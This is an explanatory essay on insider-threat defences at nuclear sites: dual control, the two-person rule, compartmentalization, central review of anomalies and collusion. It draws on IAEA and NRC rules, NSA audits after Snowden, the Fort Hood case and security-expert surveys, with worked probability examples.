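Dual control requires two people to supply a key or code before something opens or operates, but neither has to watch the other. If two keyholders open a two-lock vault together and one goes back to a desk, the other is alone with the material, even though dual control has worked as designed. Conversely, if two people watch each other all day in a room with one ordinary lock, either of them could come back alone at night.

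Sites with valuable material have reason to use both dual control and the two-person rule. Dual control stops a lone insider from starting, and the two-person rule makes it harder to misuse access once work has begun. Either can fail if an adversary coerces both people at once. Two-party approval for copying AI model weights is also dual control, unless the approver watches what happens next.

### Origins in nuclear weapons

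A former RAND analyst, quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, recalled that in the 1950s a single airman might sometimes have had access to an American nuclear weapon. The analyst's study recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls, and that weapons and missiles have coded locks. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND memorandum, proposed locks on the weapons themselves. One early design for a coded lock split the code between two custodians so that neither knew all of it.

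According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the US Air Force uses the rule to stop anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon, by mistake or on purpose. A partner who knows the procedure can catch either. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. This layout enforces dual control even if one crew member is willing to break the rules.

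### Current rules for bomb-usable material

The eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* sets out the American rules for commercial plants with large amounts of bomb-usable material. At least two people must be present for access to an area that holds such material. When staff pack a shipment, a team of two must witness the weighing and measurement and check the seals. Cameras must cover vaults and some process areas, and staff in two separate alarm stations must monitor the cameras. If anyone enters one of these areas while it is unoccupied, someone other than the alarm station operator must be present or know about it.

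Teams of at least two people must search the vehicles, packages, tools and rubbish that leave the area, and nobody on the team may have access to the area. An insider who works there is therefore less likely to work with the searchers every day.

The rules also require operators to observe people in these areas continuously, but operators can choose the method. The rules do not require two qualified people to watch each other whenever anyone handles the material. The US Department of Energy has had a two-person rule at its own sites for decades, according to *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (Lyman, 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

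### Why the protection rests on independence

Suppose 1 worker in 1,000 is malicious. One worker handles the material and another, chosen at random, watches. The chance that both are malicious is 1 in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), compared with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a worker alone is malicious.

If 1 in 1,000 workers is malicious, the chance that both the handler and the watcher are malicious is 1 in 1,000,000, assuming that the watcher's honesty does not depend on the handler's. If a malicious handler can win over the watcher 5 percent of the time, through friendship, money or a plausible story, the chance that the rule fails is fifty times higher, at 1 in 20,000 (1/1,000 × 5/100). If either of the two might persuade the other, it is about 1 in 10,000.

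Better screening also achieves less when partners can influence each other. If an operator halves the share of malicious workers, the chance that both members of an independent pair are malicious falls by three quarters, to 1 in 4 million, but the chance that a malicious handler wins over an honest watcher falls only by half, to 1 in 40,000.

Colleagues' chances of being malicious can be linked even if nobody persuades anybody. At Elektrokhimpribor in Russia, economic hardship led workers to excuse thefts by their colleagues. Suppose half of all malicious workers are at 1 site in 100, where hardship has made 1 worker in 20 malicious, and the rest are spread evenly over the other sites. The overall share is still 1 in 1,000, but both members of a random pair of colleagues are malicious in about 1 pairing in 40,000, 25 times as often as if each worker's chance were independent.

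An honest partner who misses the act is a bigger problem than any of these. If partners detect only half of malicious acts, as in the earlier example, a malicious handler gets past an honest partner in one of every 2,000 pairings. That is ten times as often as a malicious handler would succeed by recruiting the partner 5 percent of the time.

### How the second person stops being a check

The IAEA warns that the two-person rule works only if the two people do not become complacent, for example through long association. Bunn and Sagan write that union solidarity and family ties can also lead people to bend security rules. They describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Mobley called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war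 came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. The case suggests that workers may not report alarming remarks, though it does not show that they would ignore a theft, which is harder to dismiss.

A partner may also lack the skill or information to recognize wrongdoing. An office clerk standing beside a chemist satisfies the two-person rule, but may not know whether a sample is larger than it should be. In 2012 three protesters got through the fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and hammered on a building that stored highly enriched uranium. Armed guards inside heard the noise before dawn and assumed it was construction work that nobody had told them about. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider's actions would be even easier to mistake for legitimate work, as in the RAND cases where colleagues saw a crime without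 suspecting it.

A partner who notices a violation may still stay silent if the other person outranks them. The National Security Agency (NSA) Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 describes a supervisor at the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, who threatened to deny promotion to subordinates who reported security violations. This supervisor and one of those subordinates would have met the two-person rule on paper, but the subordinate would have had a strong reason not to report a violation.

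Staff can also break the rule without the records showing it. When a deadline is close and no second worker is free, one person can do the job alone and a colleague can sign for it later. Bunn and Sagan note that managers are often tempted to have staff bend security rules to meet deadlines, and that time spent on security rarely leads to promotion.

The pressure can come from money as well as deadlines. Until 2003 the company that guarded Y-12 earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its security exercises. A government inspector then found that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. The cheating involved a test rather than the two-person rule, but workers also have a reason to falsify a two-signature log if managers reward them for complete logs.

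One person may also control the equipment that enforces the rule. If a door opens only when two people present their badges, the technician who programs it might be able to make it open for one. The American rules therefore require at least two trained people to repair protection equipment. Security staff must be notified before and after the repair, and must then test the equipment. Bunn and Sagan report that guards in both the United States and Russia have switched off intrusion detectors that others relied on, not to steal anything but because they were tired of checking false alarms.

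### What rotation and cameras add

The IAEA advises managers to rotate the members of each pair whenever possible. Rotation gives partners less time to become friends and grow complacent, and limits how often two dishonest people can work together.

Suppose a site has 20 workers, two of whom are willing to steal together. If managers draw fixed pairs at random, the two have a 1 in 19 chance of becoming partners, but if they do, they work together every day. If managers draw new pairs every day, the two have a 96 percent chance of working together at least once within 60 working days, but they will average only one day in 19. A slow theft that needs 25 removals would take them 25 working days as fixed partners and about 475 (nearly two years) under daily rotation, with more inventories and searches along the way.

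Rotation does much less against an abrupt theft, because two colluding insiders need only one shift together. It helps to tell workers who their partner is only when the shift begins, which leaves them little time to prepare. Rotation also helps less in small teams. If only four people are qualified for a job, there are six possible pairs, so any two will work together often.

Rotation can also conflict with competence, because a newcomer who doesn't know what a normal day looks like may miss a small departure from procedure that a regular partner would be more likely to notice. An operator can reduce the problem by training more people for the same work, but this raises the cost.

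Cameras can record violations that a partner might not report because of friendship or fear for their promotion. The IAEA accepts surveillance by co-workers, managers, automated systems or a combination of these. Recordings also help investigators find out who did something, and the investigators at Doel lacked them. But a camera is useful only if it works and someone reviews the pictures. At Y-12, the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been out of order for months before the protesters arrived. A camera operator may also see a worker pick up a container without knowing whether the work calls for it, while a qualified partner in the room should know.

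### What the rule costs

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Requiring a second person doubles that and can also delay work. If two workers are each free 90 percent of the time, and their schedules are independent, both are free only 81 percent of the time.

The two-person rule can expose a second worker to radiation. If an hour's work gives one person a dose of 0.1 millisieverts, a partner standing equally close brings the total to 0.2. The partner could stand farther away, but might then lose a clear view. Where security and safety conflict, the IAEA wants a solution that minimizes the overall risk to workers and the public while keeping security sufficient.

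Operators also lose goodwill if they apply the rule where it adds little. Bunn and Sagan cite one expert's estimate that at least 30 percent of security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful. The number is an experienced guess, but their argument does not depend on it. They argue that employees who think a rule is senseless tend to ignore it and may then take other rules less seriously.

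American regulators have argued about these costs for years. According to Lyman, NRC staff proposed in 2011 that two qualified and authorized people be present whenever anyone handled or transferred sensitive nuclear material, sealed containers or took inventory. The staff estimated the cost at $165,000 for three Category I plants, one of them still under construction, and about $550,000 for eight less sensitive sites. Operators objected, although this comes to roughly $55,000 to $70,000 a site. That would not pay for many extra workers, so the estimate makes sense only if the sites already had a second person available for most of this work.

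RadWaste Monitor reports that in May 2013 the commissioners refused to publish the draft because of its two-person provision. They first wanted a cost-benefit analysis under an NRC rule on new requirements for existing plants. Lyman argues that no sensible calculation is possible when the benefit is preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb.

That goes too far, because the NRC could have worked out how much benefit would justify the cost. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, spending $165,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by about 1 in 60,000. That is a small reduction, but the rule may not have achieved it. Plants with the most dangerous material already had to send people in at least in pairs, so the benefit would have depended on how often those people weren't really watching each other.

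The staff dropped the provision, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the rest of the proposal in November 2013. In April 2019 the commissioners rejected the rest as well and told the staff to stop work on it, according to the NRC's notice.

### The NSA after Snowden

The NSA's experience shows how hard the rule can be to put into practice, even when an organization has a strong reason to do so. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems between August 2012 and May 2013, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. In June 2013, the month the leaks became public, the agency began work on 40 measures to protect its networks from insiders, including a two-person requirement for access to data centres and machine rooms.

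The agency told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40. The auditors then examined seven measures at four sites and found that the agency had fully carried out two, partly carried out two and failed to carry out three effectively. The two-person measure was partly carried out. Staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the rooms, but auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys. At those three sites, once a pair was inside, protection depended heavily on how closely they watched each other.

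As of March 2018, the NSA's inspector general still listed two-person access controls among the agency's unresolved problems, Sophos reported. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) found the same problem in the next year's report. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2022, nine years after the leaks, still described the controls as "not properly implemented" in data centres and equipment rooms.

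The wording barely changed over those years, so it is hard to tell whether the agency improved. The public reports omit how many rooms failed and how seriously, and an unresolved recommendation does not mean anybody exploited the gap. But the agency still had not fully put the rule into practice, despite having money, pressure from Congress and a recent disaster to learn from.

Even with perfect compliance, a two-person rule at the door of a data centre would not stop an administrator who can reach the same files over the network. The agency had planned to address this by monitoring what privileged users did and reducing their number, but the 2016 audit found that it had done neither effectively.

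## Dividing areas, duties and information, and what that costs

Compartmentalization divides a sensitive job so that no one person can do all of it, whereas the two-person rule adds a witness to a job one person could do alone. The IAEA advises operators to divide areas, duties, time and information so that a single insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority and knowledge to complete a malicious act. The insider then has to find an accomplice or do something outside normal work, which colleagues may notice or records may show.

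### Four kinds of division

Dividing areas limits which rooms each person may enter. For example, a technician may have access to one safety system but not to its backup in another room. If the technician tries to enter that room, the log records a refused entry. The IAEA asks operators to let as few people as possible into each area, and to review the access rules whenever the equipment or the work there changes.

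Dividing duties, also called separation of duties, stops one person from doing every step of a sensitive task. If the employee who takes material out of a store cannot change the store's records, they would need an accomplice to falsify the records and hide a theft. On computers, separation of duties includes the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions their work requires.

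Dividing access by time limits people to the periods when they are needed, such as their own shift. David Dale came in with the night shift to steal uranium oxide. A badge that worked only during the day might have kept him out, or at least recorded the attempt.

Information can be divided in the same way. Guards may know the patrol schedule but not which containers hold the most valuable material, while accounting staff may know which containers those are but not the schedule. Anyone who wants both has to ask for a document outside their job. The IAEA recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of who read sensitive information and when, and being especially strict about dividing information on weaknesses in the site's security.

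Unusual acts stand out only if the site has defined normal work. The operator therefore needs written procedures, advance approval for each movement of material and a daily or weekly schedule. If a custodian opens the vault when no movement is due, a reviewer can see that something is wrong even though the custodian's badge is valid.

### Five roles and five permissions

Suppose that moving material out of a store takes five permissions, which the operator divides among five roles.

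| Role | Open the vault | Sign material out | Handle it | Edit the record | Release it at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Shift supervisor | | Yes | | | |
| Process operator | | | Yes | | |
| Accountant | | | | Yes | |
| Gate officer | | | | | Yes |

The smallest group that holds all five permissions has four members: the custodian, the supervisor, the accountant and the gate officer. It doesn't need the process operator, because the custodian can also handle material. Small changes to the roles can make this group smaller.

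| Change | Smallest group |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The supervisor takes over the accountant's job | 3 |
| The supervisor may release material when the gate officer is away | 3 |
| Both of these changes | 2 |
| Only this change: the supervisor may open the vault when the custodian is away | 4 |

If the operator has already made the other two changes, the last one leaves the supervisor with every permission except handling the material. It looks harmless because someone else still has to do the handling, but one more exception, perhaps to cover for a sick colleague, would let the supervisor do everything alone. An operator therefore has to work out the smallest group again before approving any exception, counting the exceptions already in force.

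A theft may require fewer conspirators than there are people in the group. An honest gate officer might release material on a forged order, and a thief who doesn't mind being discovered later doesn't need to alter the record. At Luch, Leonid Smirnov needed only to handle the uranium, because the plant's write-off for processing losses already covered what he took.

### Why the divisions wear away

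Filling all five roles around the clock takes at least 21 full-time jobs. The work also stops more often. If each role has somebody available 95 percent of the time, and absences are independent, all five roles are covered only 77 percent of the time. Managers who need to move material the rest of the time have a good reason to grant exceptions.

A small research reactor may not have enough staff to separate every duty. The IAEA accepts that not every measure suits every site. If only two people are available, the most useful division is probably between handling the material and keeping its records, because one person who does both could steal material and hide the loss in the records.

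People also accumulate permissions as they change jobs. An accountant who becomes a supervisor but keeps the old computer account has the same powers as the merged role in the example, even though the staff list still shows two posts. If 10 people change posts each year and the operator forgets to cancel one person's old permissions, five people will hold two sets after five years. The IAEA wants access cancelled when a person's position ends, even if they stay with the organization. Loosely controlled access left the Doel investigators with too many suspects.

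Safety often requires wider access. Control-room operators have to understand the whole plant, because a fault in one system may first show up in another. Fire crews can't wait at every locked door while a fire spreads. The IAEA asks operators to set access rules for emergencies in advance, and to plan for the possibility that someone taking part in the response could be an adversary.

Maintenance weakens the divisions for longer than an emergency does. Contractors may work in many areas at once while some alarms and locks are out of service. People whose trustworthiness the site has not checked should have an escort who knows which areas and tasks are approved for them. Escorts do little to protect computer systems, because a vendor may want to keep remote access long after the visit. The IAEA advises operators to grant such access only according to the risk.

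Some jobs cross these divisions. Designers need to know how the parts of the system fit together, and auditors need to check all of them. Anyone who controls the badge machine could get every permission in the table. The IAEA therefore wants operators to protect the equipment that issues badges and grants access, and to vet network administrators more often and more thoroughly than human resources staff.

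### When nobody puts the warning signs together

Compartmentalization also divides what people know about their colleagues. On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in Texas. Bunn and Sagan include the case in their guide for nuclear managers because Hasan had given many warnings and different organizations held different parts of the evidence.

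| Evidence | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist statements in class | Classmates and superiors | The FBI |
| Detailed files on Hasan's conduct | The hospital and university where Hasan trained | The investigator in Washington |
| First two messages to a radical cleric | FBI offices in San Diego and Washington | Hasan's superiors |
| Later messages | The San Diego office | The investigator in Washington and Hasan's superiors |

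The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011) describes what the Army knew about Hasan. He defended suicide bombing in class at least twice, and wrote three times that Muslim Americans in the military might kill fellow soldiers. An instructor stopped one of his presentations after two minutes because the class was protesting. Both directors of his training programmes ranked him in the bottom quarter, yet his official evaluations praised his work on Islam and criticised him only for missing a fitness test.

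The FBI learned of Hasan separately. In December 2008 he began writing to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a cleric whom the San Diego office was investigating, and in January that office asked the Washington office to look into Hasan. Winter, deputy chair of a commission that examined the FBI's handling of the case, describes the response in *Lessons from Fort Hood* (2012). A supervisor in Washington took nearly 50 days to read the request and assign it. The investigator, on loan from a Defense Department agency, waited another 90 days, then completed the assessment in four hours.

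The investigator could open only a limited set of army records, which contained the praise for Hasan but not the complaints about him. He did not know that the FBI database holding the messages existed, so he missed 12 more messages from Hasan and two replies from al-Aulaqi. He concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. San Diego staff thought this work was "slim" but did not take the dispute to headquarters. Each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan.

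An attempt to keep information from a possible suspect made matters worse. San Diego staff considered sending the military an intelligence report but held it back because they feared Hasan might see it. They had misread "Comm Officer" in his record as "communications officer" instead of "commissioned officer". Washington corrected the mistake in May, but San Diego did not reconsider. Winter saw no reason why it should have, because Washington had just cleared Hasan. *Strengthening The FBI To Prevent Domestic Terrorist Attacks*, a chapter of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's 2011 report, calls the misreading "a very consequential mistake". It adds that military staff on loan to the FBI needed an FBI supervisor's permission to share information with their own agencies.

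Divided information explains why the Washington investigator saw mostly praise, but not why the Army failed to act, because the officers who kept promoting Hasan knew about his statements and his poor work. Bunn and Sagan point to other reasons, including a cumbersome removal process and the officers' knowledge that he would soon move to another base. The Army kept detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved, so the next commander could not consult them.

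San Diego had all the messages, but its system did not automatically link new ones to old ones, and none contained an overt threat. The senators think a thorough investigation would have made it much more likely that someone would connect the messages with Hasan's public statements. Winter declined to speculate about what different decisions would have achieved.

### Reviewing anomalies centrally

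Sites can keep information divided and still bring the warning signs together. The IAEA asks operators to report and investigate security irregularities, and to review all access requests, approved or not. Each department could keep its own files but send a short report of any unusual event to a small review group. The group would then know, for example, that an accountant had asked for the patrol schedule, without seeing the schedule itself.

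Suppose a site has 1,000 employees, and three departments each watch for a different sign, such as a refused entry, an odd working hour or a request for files outside someone's job. If 1 in 20 honest employees shows each sign in a given year, each department has a list of about 50 people and little reason to single out any of them. If the signs are independent, the site can expect an honest employee to appear on all three lists only about once in eight years (1,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.125 a year). A reviewer with all three lists can pick out a name that no department would notice.

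The signs may not be independent, because someone who has just changed projects could easily show all three. In a study of sabotage against computer systems that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the insiders had already caused their supervisors or colleagues concern. That suggests signs often appear beforehand, but the figure does not measure how many honest employees cause similar concern.

Central review also depends on honest reports. A group that had collected only Hasan's official evaluations would have found almost nothing but praise. The reviewers are another risk, because they know whom the site suspects. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his own name. Reviewers therefore need supervision, including a log of their searches that they cannot alter.

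After Fort Hood, the FBI began requiring its task forces to report any counterterrorism inquiry into a member of the military to a national office, which then informs the relevant military agency. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the FBI had already coordinated more than 90 percent of its existing investigations with a military connection, so the new rule targeted a small but dangerous remainder.

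The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, has found central coordination difficult. It set up an insider threat programme in 2014, but GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reports that more than eight years later it had not carried out all the required measures. It had not met seven of the 26 minimum requirements, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. The department had not ensured that employees knew how to identify and report possible insider threats, or clearly defined contractors' responsibilities.

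Responsibility for the programme was also divided. Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal* reports the auditors' warning that the programme cannot be fully effective unless the offices involved integrate their work better. By April 2025 the department had revised the order governing the programme, according to GAO (2025).

Operators could test whether a programme connects warning signs by staging a harmless anomaly in each of three departments, all involving the same volunteer, and checking whether the reviewers link them. Counting completed requirements shows only how much of the programme exists.

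## Collusion, and designs that assume one insider

Collusion is cooperation in a malicious act, either between insiders or between an insider and outsiders. Many insider defences are weak against it because they rely on one employee to check another. A review group that links one employee's odd acts may also miss a plan that two employees share, because each of them may do only one odd thing.

### What a second insider changes

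In the earlier example of a nonviolent clerk who tries to steal a numbered box, a supervisor has a 20 percent chance of noticing, a colleague in the room 50 percent and a search at the exit 60 percent. An accomplice in any of these posts removes that check.

| Accomplice | Chance of catching the clerk |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Supervisor | 80% |
| Colleague in the room | 68% |
| Searcher at the exit | 60% |
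| Colleague and searcher | 20% |

The most useful single accomplice works at the strongest check, which here is the exit search. With the searcher's help, the clerk's chance of success rises from 16 to 40 percent. If the colleague helps too, it reaches 80 percent.

A second insider most weakens measures that rely only on one person checking another. Under the two-person rule, two accomplices can take the material together and both sign the log. Where one employee handles the material and another keeps the records, the record keeper can hide the other's theft. The two can also vouch for each other if questioned.

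An operator can still stop two colluding insiders by dividing the work among more people. In the earlier example of five roles, a custodian and an accountant working together would also need help from the shift supervisor and the gate officer.

### Help for outsiders

An insider who helps outsiders usually makes an attack easier but not undetectable. Suppose guards need 8 minutes to arrive and outsiders face 12 minutes of barriers after the first alarm. If an insider opens a door that would have taken 5 minutes to break through, the attackers need only 7 minutes and the guards arrive a minute late. If an insider in the alarm station ignores the first alarm, and the next one sounds 6 minutes later, the guards arrive 2 minutes late. An insider who only supplies information, as Ethan Melzer did, changes neither the guards' response time nor the time the barriers take, but can still help attackers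 overwhelm the guards.

The attackers still have to get in, so ordinary physical protection works to some extent. One more barrier near the target that takes 3 minutes to defeat would let the guards arrive in time in both cases, provided the insider cannot open it too. A second alarm station would give someone else a chance to act on the ignored alarm.

These remedies do much less against two insiders with valid badges, because the pair may never set off an alarm. The operator instead needs a check by somebody outside the conspiracy, such as a searcher who works with neither of them.

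### What official threat descriptions assume

Bunn and Sagan write that many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider. Outside researchers can rarely check this for a particular country because countries keep most of the content of their design basis threats secret. The United States publishes a general version, which has been in its regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

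The older wording on theft included a conspiracy of insiders, but the current wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, does not. The older wording appears in a questionnaire that Bunn and Harrell (2014) used to survey security experts in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*.

| | Before the 2007 revision | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Inside help for outside attackers | May include "a knowledgeable individual" | "Knowledgeable inside assistance", with no number |
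| Insiders acting without outsiders: sabotage | One insider, who may be an employee in any position | "An internal threat" |
| Insiders acting without outsiders: theft | An employee in any position, or a conspiracy between individuals in any position | "An internal threat" |

In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider the possibility that several employees might assist an attack, and the revision then broadened the passage on inside help. The new text is vaguer about insiders who act without outsiders. The phrase "an internal threat" could cover a conspiracy, since it doesn't limit the number of insiders, but the public wording doesn't require an operator to plan for a conspiracy.

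The details are in documents that the public cannot see. The NRC can revise these documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes fit its wording. The NRC could therefore raise or lower the number of insiders that sites must plan for without the public knowing.

Another American rule does explicitly address collusion between two people. FindLaw's *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* reproduces the accounting requirements for material of "moderate strategic significance", which is roughly Category II. The operator's checks must be able to detect false data from any one employee, or from two people colluding if at least one has authorized access to the material. The rule covers falsified accounts, but not every way two people might steal or sabotage material.

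The US Department of Energy sets its own design basis threat for the sites it runs and does not publish it. In the survey, one expert said it was generally comparable to the NRC's and another said it was more demanding. Experts from every participating country said their country used a design basis threat, but we can't tell from this how many insiders each one includes. Countries also differ in who draws up the threat. Bunn and Harrell report that in China each operator wrote its own and the national regulators approved it.

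International guidance lets each state decide how many insiders to design against. The IAEA asks for sabotage scenarios with "one or more insider adversaries" and for collusion scenarios "as appropriate", but its advice on compartmentalization considers only "one insider".

### What security experts believe

For their survey in 2012, Bunn and Harrell approached experts in all 26 countries that had nuclear weapons or enough weapons-usable material to need Category I protection. Experts from 16 of these countries replied, along with experts from Norway and Australia, which held smaller amounts. Most either managed security at a site with such material or worked for a national regulator. Bunn and Harrell promised them anonymity. They usually questioned one person per country, but included two Americans and three Russians.

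The experts rated how credible various adversaries were in their own country, from "incredible" to "highly credible". They were asked for their personal judgement, which could differ from official policy. The table covers 18 sets of answers from 15 countries, because the Czech, German and British experts did not answer this part.

| Adversary | Highly credible | Somewhat credible | Modestly credible | Incredible |
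|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single insider | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Small group of outsiders | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Small group of insiders | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Bunn and Sagan cite this survey as showing that nobody considered a threat from several insiders highly credible, but that is true only when each country's answers are averaged. One American expert, answering for the Department of Energy, gave a small group of insiders the top rating, while the other American expert called it modestly credible. Still, 14 of the 18 sets of answers put a group of insiders in one of the two lowest categories.

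The experts interpreted "credible" differently. Some rated how likely an adversary was to appear, and others how likely it was to defeat the site's security. A group of insiders can do anything one insider can, so experts rating the chance of success had no reason to rate the group lower. Yet 15 of the 18 sets of answers rated the group lower than the single insider, and only the French expert rated it higher. Most of the low ratings therefore probably mean that the experts did not expect such groups to form, not that they thought their sites could stop one.

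The ratings also don't show what governments require. The questionnaire asked the experts to compare their country's design basis threat for theft with the NRC's, and quoted the wording from before 2007, which included the conspiracy clause. The experts from Hungary, India and Norway said their country's threat was generally comparable, yet all three called a small group of insiders "incredible". They may have been comparing the two descriptions as a whole, or their governments may plan for a threat that the experts personally dismiss.

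### Evidence that insiders conspire

Bunn and Harrell see "undue complacency" in some of these ratings. They argue that insiders fairly often work together in thefts from secure non-nuclear sites, citing the 1990 RAND collection of insider crimes. Bunn and Sagan put the share of conspiracies in that collection at about 10 percent. But the collection's own breakdown lists insiders working with other insiders in 12 of 62 crimes, or 19 percent, and with outsiders in 32.

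Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for nuclear sites. The collection leaves out unsolved crimes, so it could overstate or understate the share of conspiracies. A conspiracy may be easier to solve because any member can confess, or harder because the members can hide evidence for one another. Still, the breakdown suggests that insiders collude more often with outsiders than with each other. The experts in the survey made a similar judgement. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave theft by insiders and outsiders together an average of 2.6, and theft by a small group of insiders 1.9.

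The most serious known nuclear example is from Russia. According to Bunn and Sagan, a group of insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, first revealed the attempt and claimed credit for stopping it. Victor Erastov, then head of material accounting at the Ministry of Atomic Energy, gave more detail in an interview published in 2000. Neither account identified the material. The claim that it was highly enriched uranium comes from Bunn's interview with a ministry official in 2000.

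The attempt is fairly well supported. The FSB had an interest in exaggerating a success, but the ministry had little reason to confirm an invented plot at a Russian nuclear site. The claim that the group could have obtained enough for a bomb is weaker, because it depends on the type of material, which only one unnamed source reported. If the uranium was enriched to 90 percent, like the uranium at Luch, it contained about 16.7 kg of uranium-235. That is two-thirds of the IAEA's significant quantity and more than three times the threshold for Category I. All these details come from Russian officials, and they don't show whether the facility's own security would have stopped the theft without the FSB.

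There have been other conspiracies at nuclear sites. Two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia said they had damaged its new fuel together in 1979, and a group of staff diverted isotopes from Elektrokhimpribor in Russia. These cases are too few to show how often insiders conspire, but they make it hard to call the threat "incredible".

### Too many combinations to test

An operator planning for conspiracies has to decide which ones to consider. A site with 200 staff has 200 possible lone insiders, 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) and 1,313,400 possible groups of three (200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6). If an analyst spent one hour on each, the pairs would take about ten working years and the groups of three nearly 700. The analysis would then have to be repeated for each target.

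The IAEA therefore suggests judging the measures that hinder collusion, such as compartmentalization, surveillance and preventive measures, instead of trying to write enough scenarios. An operator can check whether managers rotate the members of each pair, whether the cameras work and whether anyone has kept permissions from an old job. These checks take much less work, but the operator can't use them to determine how likely a particular pair would be to succeed.

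Analysts have far fewer combinations to check if they count roles instead of people. If the 200 staff fill 12 roles, and everyone in a role has the same access, there are 78 kinds of pair, including pairs in the same role, and 364 kinds of trio. A computer could also compare the access lists of all 19,900 pairs of staff almost instantly and pick out the pairs that together hold every permission needed for a theft.

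Access lists, however, omit much of what makes a conspiracy dangerous, such as who knows the patrol schedule, whose forged order a colleague would believe, or who has borrowed someone else's password. A pair that looks harmless on the lists may therefore still be able to complete a theft. The computer check is most useful for finding exceptions that an operator has granted by mistake.

### The case for assuming one insider

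One argument for assuming a single insider is that recruiting an accomplice is risky for the recruiter. Suppose a malicious employee approaches colleagues one at a time, and one in ten agrees to help, three in ten report the approach, and the rest refuse but keep quiet. The employee has a 25 percent chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports the plan, and about a 6 percent chance of finding two.

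This assumes that the employee chooses colleagues at random. A careful recruiter would approach friends, relatives or people who have already broken a rule. If three in ten of these people would agree and one in ten would report the approach, the chance of finding one accomplice rises to 75 percent and of finding two to 56 percent. An outside group could also recruit two employees separately, so that neither has to risk approaching the other.

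Larger groups are also more likely to leak. If each member has a 5 percent chance every month of confessing, confiding in somebody or making a revealing mistake, a lone insider keeps a year-long plan secret 54 percent of the time and a group of three only 16 percent. But three people may work faster than one, and if they finish in two months, they keep the secret 74 percent of the time. The risk of leaks is therefore a better defence against slow thefts than quick ones.

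The remaining argument for assuming one insider is cost. An operator would have to pay for a third person to keep any two conspirators from being alone with the material, and three conspirators could still defeat that arrangement. In Bunn and Harrell's survey, operators' worries about the cost and impact of changes scored highest among four obstacles to better security, though they averaged only 2 out of 4. The NRC does not intend its design basis threats to be worst cases and notes that there is "no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived".

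An operator has to limit the number of insiders it plans for, but that doesn't mean the limit should be one. To decide how many outside attackers sites should plan for, the NRC analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. It mentions no comparable analysis in its published discussion of inside help. If designers used the RAND collection in the same way, they would have to plan for more than one insider, because a limit of one would exclude 12 of the 62 crimes.

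Even if conspiracies are rare, they could account for a larger share of successful thefts than of attempts. Suppose nine in ten thieves act alone and succeed 16 percent of the time, like the clerk, while the rest have an accomplice at the exit and succeed 40 percent of the time. Conspiracies would then be 10 percent of attempts but about 22 percent of successes.

### Between one insider and everyone

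Bunn and Harrell propose that every country with nuclear weapons or weapons-usable material should, at a minimum, protect them against a modest group of well-armed outsiders, one well-placed insider, and outsiders working with an insider. They say countries that face more capable adversaries should do more. The minimum does not include two insiders working together, although Bunn and Harrell criticize experts for dismissing that threat. Bunn and Sagan go further and recommend substantial protection against a small group of insiders "wherever possible".

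An operator could limit this higher standard to the areas with the most dangerous material and continue to plan for one insider elsewhere on the site. If 12 of a site's 200 staff are allowed to enter the vault with Category I material, they form 66 possible pairs. Some people who never enter the vault could also help a thief because they control the alarms, records, badges or gates. If there are 15 of these people, including them raises the number of pairs to 351, which analysts could still examine one by one.

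This approach would cost much less than planning for conspiracies everywhere, and it fits the IAEA's principle of matching effort to consequence. Its weakness is that two insiders could slowly collect a Category I amount of material from a less protected area, so the operator would also have to watch for repeated small losses outside the vault.

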